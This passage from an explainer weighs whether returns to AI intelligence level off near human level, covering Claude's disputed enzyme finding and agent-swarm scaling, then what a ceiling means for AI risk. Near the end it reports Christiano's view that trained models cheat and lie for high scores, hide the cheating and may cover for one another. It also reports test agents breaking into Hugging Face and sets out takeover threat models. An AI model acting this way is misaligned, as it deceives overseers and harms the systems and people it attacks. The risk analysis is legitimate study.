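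Whether the finding is new is disputed. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claims to have discovered only the pattern of repeats beside it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calls it "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that Mestre's team had studied the system for four years and had shared important findings with Claude during that time. Mestre asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or with help from that work. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on users' input and that its biologists have no access to records of that input. No one has produced evidence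 that Claude used the Copenhagen work.

The pattern was in existing data, but hardly anyone had noticed it. If Claude worked independently, it found in a day what specialists had been studying for years, but the episode is much weaker evidence about AI's ability if Claude had help.

The next steps needed a laboratory. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* reports that human researchers confirmed the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does in nature or whether it can edit genes. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where results can be checked fairly quickly.

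### How much the existing facts already imply

In a July 2026 essay quoted on Noahpinion, the investor Clifford Sosin argued that people have only "a thin scatter of facts about the world" and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. He wrote that a smarter reasoner fills these gaps better in simple fields such as coding but produces no new facts, and concluded that the limit is "contact with reality".

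Reasoning alone adds no observations, but it is unclear how much more people could learn from the ones they have. Amodei thinks scientists who were better at connecting what is already known could make hundreds of major discoveries. His example is CRISPR, which biologists knew about in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a general gene-editing tool.

CRISPR is a less clear example than he suggests. Biologists first had to learn that the DNA between CRISPR's repeated sequences matched viral DNA, which they discovered around 2005 by comparing it with virus genomes. Experiments then showed how the system cuts DNA. A genius in 1990 would have lacked most of these facts, though one in 2008 might have saved several years.

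In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a link between two sets of medical papers. One described unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers in the cold. The other reported that fish oil thins the blood. Researchers in the two fields hardly read each other's work. Swanson could suggest fish oil as a treatment without any new experiments, but testing the idea required a trial. A small one later found that fish oil helped some patients.

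For other problems, the necessary facts are missing. McCarty retells the story of a London laboratory that took six months to discover why a project was failing. A chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into the dishes and disrupting a reaction. Someone with only the written records could have suspected contamination, but would have had to examine the dishes to be sure.

### Two ways to measure the gap

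Researchers could test how much people miss by training an AI model only on papers and data from before a certain year and asking it what to try next. They could then count how many later discoveries it proposed and how many years early. They would have to count the bad proposals too, since a list of a million guesses would include some good ones. Keeping later knowledge out would be hard. Ordinary models have already been trained on text about CRISPR gene editing, so somebody would have to train a new one from scratch on the much smaller body of older text. Researchers could also vary the cutoff. If a model proposed CRISPR gene editing with data up to 2008 but not with data up to 1995, the idea probably depended on experiments done between those years.

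The other test is to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. McCarty asks whether *E. coli* will make a working protein if a biologist gives it a particular plant gene, and says nobody really knows without trying it. Experts and machines could submit sealed predictions for a thousand such genes before a laboratory runs the experiments. Protein scientists have held a contest of this kind since 1994, using structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's victory in the 2020 contest convinced many of them that the system worked.

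Unlike elections, laboratory experiments can be repeated, so researchers could also estimate the highest accuracy any predictor could reach. If two runs of the same experiment agree 90% of the time, and all the experiments are equally reliable, even a perfect predictor would be right only about 95% of the time. Experts who scored 60% would then be far below the limit. If machines did no better than the experts, researchers could give both more measurements of the cells and see whether their predictions improved. A large improvement would support Sosin.

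Some early evidence suggests that machines can get more out of the existing literature than experts do. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed language models and neuroscientists pairs of research summaries, one with the real result and one with an altered one. The models picked the real summary 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. But the experiments were already complete, and the altered summaries may have contained small clues that would be missing when predicting the result of a new experiment.

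## What a ceiling near human level would change about the danger from AI

If intelligence stops paying off near human level, the worst dangers people fear from AI may seem to go away. Yarvin and Hanania both argue along these lines, and the reasoning has four steps:

1. Above roughly the level of the best human experts, extra intelligence improves results very little.
2. AI therefore cannot greatly outthink people.
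3. Because it cannot greatly outthink people, it cannot gain decisive power over them.
4. Because it cannot gain decisive power over them, the risk of an extreme disaster is small.

Step 1 is false of chess and mathematics, but it may be true of skills that matter more in a struggle for power, such as political strategy. Even if it is true of all of those, critics can still reject each of the later steps:

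| Objection | Step it attacks |
|---|---|
| An agent slightly better at many tasks can be much better at work that combines them | 2 |
| Machines no wiser than people can be faster, more numerous and better coordinated | 3 |
| A small lead can decide a contest in which the winner takes most | 3 |
| AI can do great harm without controlling anyone | 4 |

### Faster and more numerous, but no wiser

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones. They can take in and produce information faster, think faster, and hold more in working memory. They can also move from one computer to another, copy themselves along with everything they have learned, and share experience directly. All six advantages grow as computers improve, and most of them would remain even if the quality of thought had a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI is unlikely to level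 off near human level, at least if groups of AI systems are counted as well as single ones.

Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that today's AI systems work about ten times as fast as people. They can also work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, which makes them about 42 times as productive per week (Patel says roughly 50). In a week-long crisis, an AI no wiser than its human opponents could do as much work as one of them does in ten months. It would lose some of that time waiting for replies or deliveries. But in the persuasion experiments, speed and length accounted for the models' entire lead over coached debaters.

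The number of AI systems could also grow very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could replace each AI system running today with more copies than there are people. Spending may not keep growing that fast, but better chips and algorithms alone would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by at least three quarters each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost at most about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A ceiling on ability would not stop this fall in cost, so expert-level thinking could still become extremely cheap.

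The traditional picture of superintelligence is a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls this idea almost certainly wrong. A ceiling on individual minds would be a strong objection to it, but a much weaker objection to the idea of a very large population of ordinary experts.

On Noahpinion, Smith gives three reasons to expect machines to transform the economy even if they don't think much better than people. These reasons also bear on power. The first is that machines are easy to copy.

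The second is that machines could gather know-how that no one person has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking equipment that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. Smith says rivals can't steal the method because it consists of countless small tricks spread among employees, who don't always notice they use them. An AI that recorded everything workers did could collect such tricks and test improvements. Specialized know-how would then give people less protection against a machine, or against a rival who had one.

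The third reason is the "cloud laws" described earlier, patterns too diffuse for people to grasp. It contradicts step 1, because a machine that can use patterns that no group of people could is getting useful results by thinking in ways they can't.

### Whether more agents can solve harder problems

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones. If results grew with the square root of the number of agents (an exponent of 0.5), doubling the results would take four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.1, it would take 1,024 times as many. Naam thinks the best evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or something weaker.

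According to Naam, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is about 0.1. However, experiments also need chips and time, so the small increase may reflect a shortage of those more than a weakness of the agents.

Direct tests give better support. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 improved most when the number of agents rose from one to ten. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that a lead agent with four or five helpers beat a single agent at writing programs, but cost much more and gained less on harder tasks.

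OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is the most famous success for a large group of AI agents. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. But Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Understanding AI, gives the group less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model the rest. He says 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, though OpenAI hasn't tested this because it would be too expensive.

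Ord estimates that, because agents get in one another's way, n agents running an OpenAI model work only between n^0.5 and n^0.7 times as fast as one, which is similar to human teams. For 10,000 agents, that is 100 to 630 times as fast. If the same range applied to the Navier–Stokes run, a single agent would have needed between one and six years, assuming it could have finished the job. On these assumptions, the group added speed but no new ability, as Naam argues. But an opponent that finishes six years of a single agent's work in four days would still be hard to compete with.

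Other experiments suggest that teams can get better results as well as save time. In September, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams scored higher on some tests than single agents, even when the single agents had plenty of time. On one task, only the team finished. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gave agents 12 hours to improve their answers to each of 12 problems, ranging from chip programming to formal mathematics. Teams of ten scored higher than agents working separately, and their lead grew with the number of agents. The agents used a fairly small model and could have their work scored at any time, so the result may not hold for more capable models or for problems where progress is hard to measure.

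In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell explains why adding researchers often helps less than expected. Two research teams that make the same discovery are worth little more than one, whereas two identical factories make twice as many goods as one. Some research steps also have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell writes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

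Trammell thinks the number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on the tools for dividing and combining their work, and those tools can improve. AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's records without years of training. But the copies have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

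Coordination among AI agents has already improved faster than some specialists expected. The management professor Ethan Mollick thought people would have to design organizations for agents with great care, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (One Useful Thing), he concedes that agents have learned to organize their own work. So the diminishing returns Naam describes could come from current agents, from research itself, or from both.

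Naam mainly asks whether huge numbers of agents could set off an intelligence explosion. In an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Ruling out an explosion is not enough to support the reassuring argument, because a group of agents that gains only speed could still act before people had time to respond.

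### Small leads and large prizes

Step 3 assumes that a small advantage in thinking brings only a small advantage in power. This can fail when winners keep what they win. Suppose an AI and its human opponents hold 100 units of resources between them and compete for one unit at a time. If the AI starts with a units and wins each round with probability p, its chance of ending up with everything is

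(1 − r^a)/(1 − r^100), where r = (1 − p)/p

Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem.

| AI's starting share | Chance of taking everything if it wins 50% of rounds | If it wins 52% | If it wins 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

An AI that starts with a tenth of the resources and wins 52% of rounds is more likely than not to end up with all of them. A small forecasting edge can multiply a trader's money in the same way.

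Real opponents who noticed that they were losing could change tactics, join forces or refuse to compete. If everything depended on a single round, a 52% chance of winning would stay 52%, because the edge would have no further rounds in which to add up. Near a ceiling, many contests may also end in a draw, as games between top chess engines do, and a slightly better player would gain very little. A small edge is most worrying in contests that people don't recognize as contests, such as years of ordinary business deals.

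Small advantages can also compound across tasks. Suppose a project has 20 stages and its result is the product of how well each stage goes. An agent that does 5% better at every stage gets a result 2.65 times as good (1.05²⁰). Genewein and colleagues suggest that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything. But a large organization can have an expert for each stage, so the system would have a smaller advantage over a well-run company or government than over any one person.

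### Harm without control

Hanania originally assumed that an AI would have to gain power through politics, where predicting people is hard. In *Comments on "Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?"*, he says the most important replies challenged that assumption. An AI might kill people or threaten to, which wouldn't require it to predict in detail how a society would react. A ceiling on political skill therefore doesn't limit every route to disaster. An attack would still need materials, equipment and probably tests, so it would face some of the same delays as drug development.

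In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* reports that roughly 1,200 agents divided the tasks, so they did harm through numbers and coordination, without far-superhuman ability.

The number of AI agents matters most when an attacker needs to succeed only once. If defenders stop 99% of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Stopping 99.99% would reduce that chance to 1%. Copies of one model are likely to try similar things, so 100 agents may amount to far fewer than 100 independent attempts. This similarity could also help defenders, since a fix that stops one copy may stop them all.

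### If the limit lies far above people

Even a machine far above human level might still have to wait for factories, experiments or other people's consent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan criticize both AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics for assuming that superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. But they treat bottlenecks as only a starting point for analysis. Clinical trials slow down new drugs, for example, but governments could find ways to speed up testing. A bottleneck that protects people today may therefore be gone in ten years, perhaps because people chose to remove it.

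Defenders would have AI too, so the danger would depend on an attacker's lead over the defenders' AI rather than over unaided people. In correspondence chess, players who may consult engines usually draw. Genewein and colleagues expect falling costs to lead both attackers and defenders, in cybersecurity for instance, to use far more AI.

The point where returns flatten also affects how much of a lead the newest model gives its owner. While returns are steep, a model six months ahead could be much more capable than its rivals, but once they flatten, last year's model would be nearly as good, and people would have had a year to find its faults. A ceiling near human level would therefore help defenders who fall slightly behind, but it would also let attackers get nearly the best ability from cheap, widely available models. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available,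 and want governments and companies to invest more in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

None of this helps if the defenders' own AI is untrustworthy. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it better. Models that share this fault might fail to report one another. Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He rejects step 1 because he expects billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything, but the danger he describes also comes partly from their speed and numbers.

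### A deliberate limit on model intelligence

*Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that in October 2026 several speakers at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI executives, officials and researchers, said the world may want to impose a ceiling on how intelligent future systems can become. The speakers gave few details, and the conference's rules prevented Newton from naming them. A strict ceiling could amount to a ban on superhuman AI.

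Newton describes several forms such a limit might take. Governments or companies could restrict the use of the best models for AI research, limit the computing power a system can use or the number of copies it can run, or keep models above some level of ability off the market. Amodei has called for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Newton points out that no single company or country could impose these limits on everyone, that the means of enforcing them don't yet exist, and that the current US government opposes them.

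If returns to intelligence flatten near human level, a cap on models' ability set above that level would achieve little, because models beyond it would hardly be more capable. Limits on their speed, number of copies and computing power would do more. A cap on ability could prevent a dangerous lead if returns flatten far above human level, but it would also mean giving up much more valuable research. Companies and governments would then have stronger reasons to cheat, so the cap would need stronger enforcement.

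A cap would also have to be low if small leads can be decisive. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* argues that people must learn to manage systems smarter than themselves by the time modestly superhuman AI arrives, rather than by the time far more capable AI does. Because returns flatten at different points in different fields, one overall limit could be too strict for medicine and too loose for hacking. Separate limits for dangerous abilities would avoid that problem if developers could train a model to be good at medicine without making it good at hacking.

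Smith doubts that slowing down would help much. In his November essay on Noahpinion, he argues that halving the pace of progress might delay an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, and that a complete halt is unrealistic. He also argues that steady progress would make AI superhuman in most fields within fairly few years anyway. Christiano wants to slow down now to give people time to build the security and governance they would need to stop later. The value of a few extra years depends partly on where returns flatten. Defenders could use those years to catch up with the most capable systems, and they would not fall far behind again if AI is close to a limit, but they would have to keep catching up if the limit is distant.
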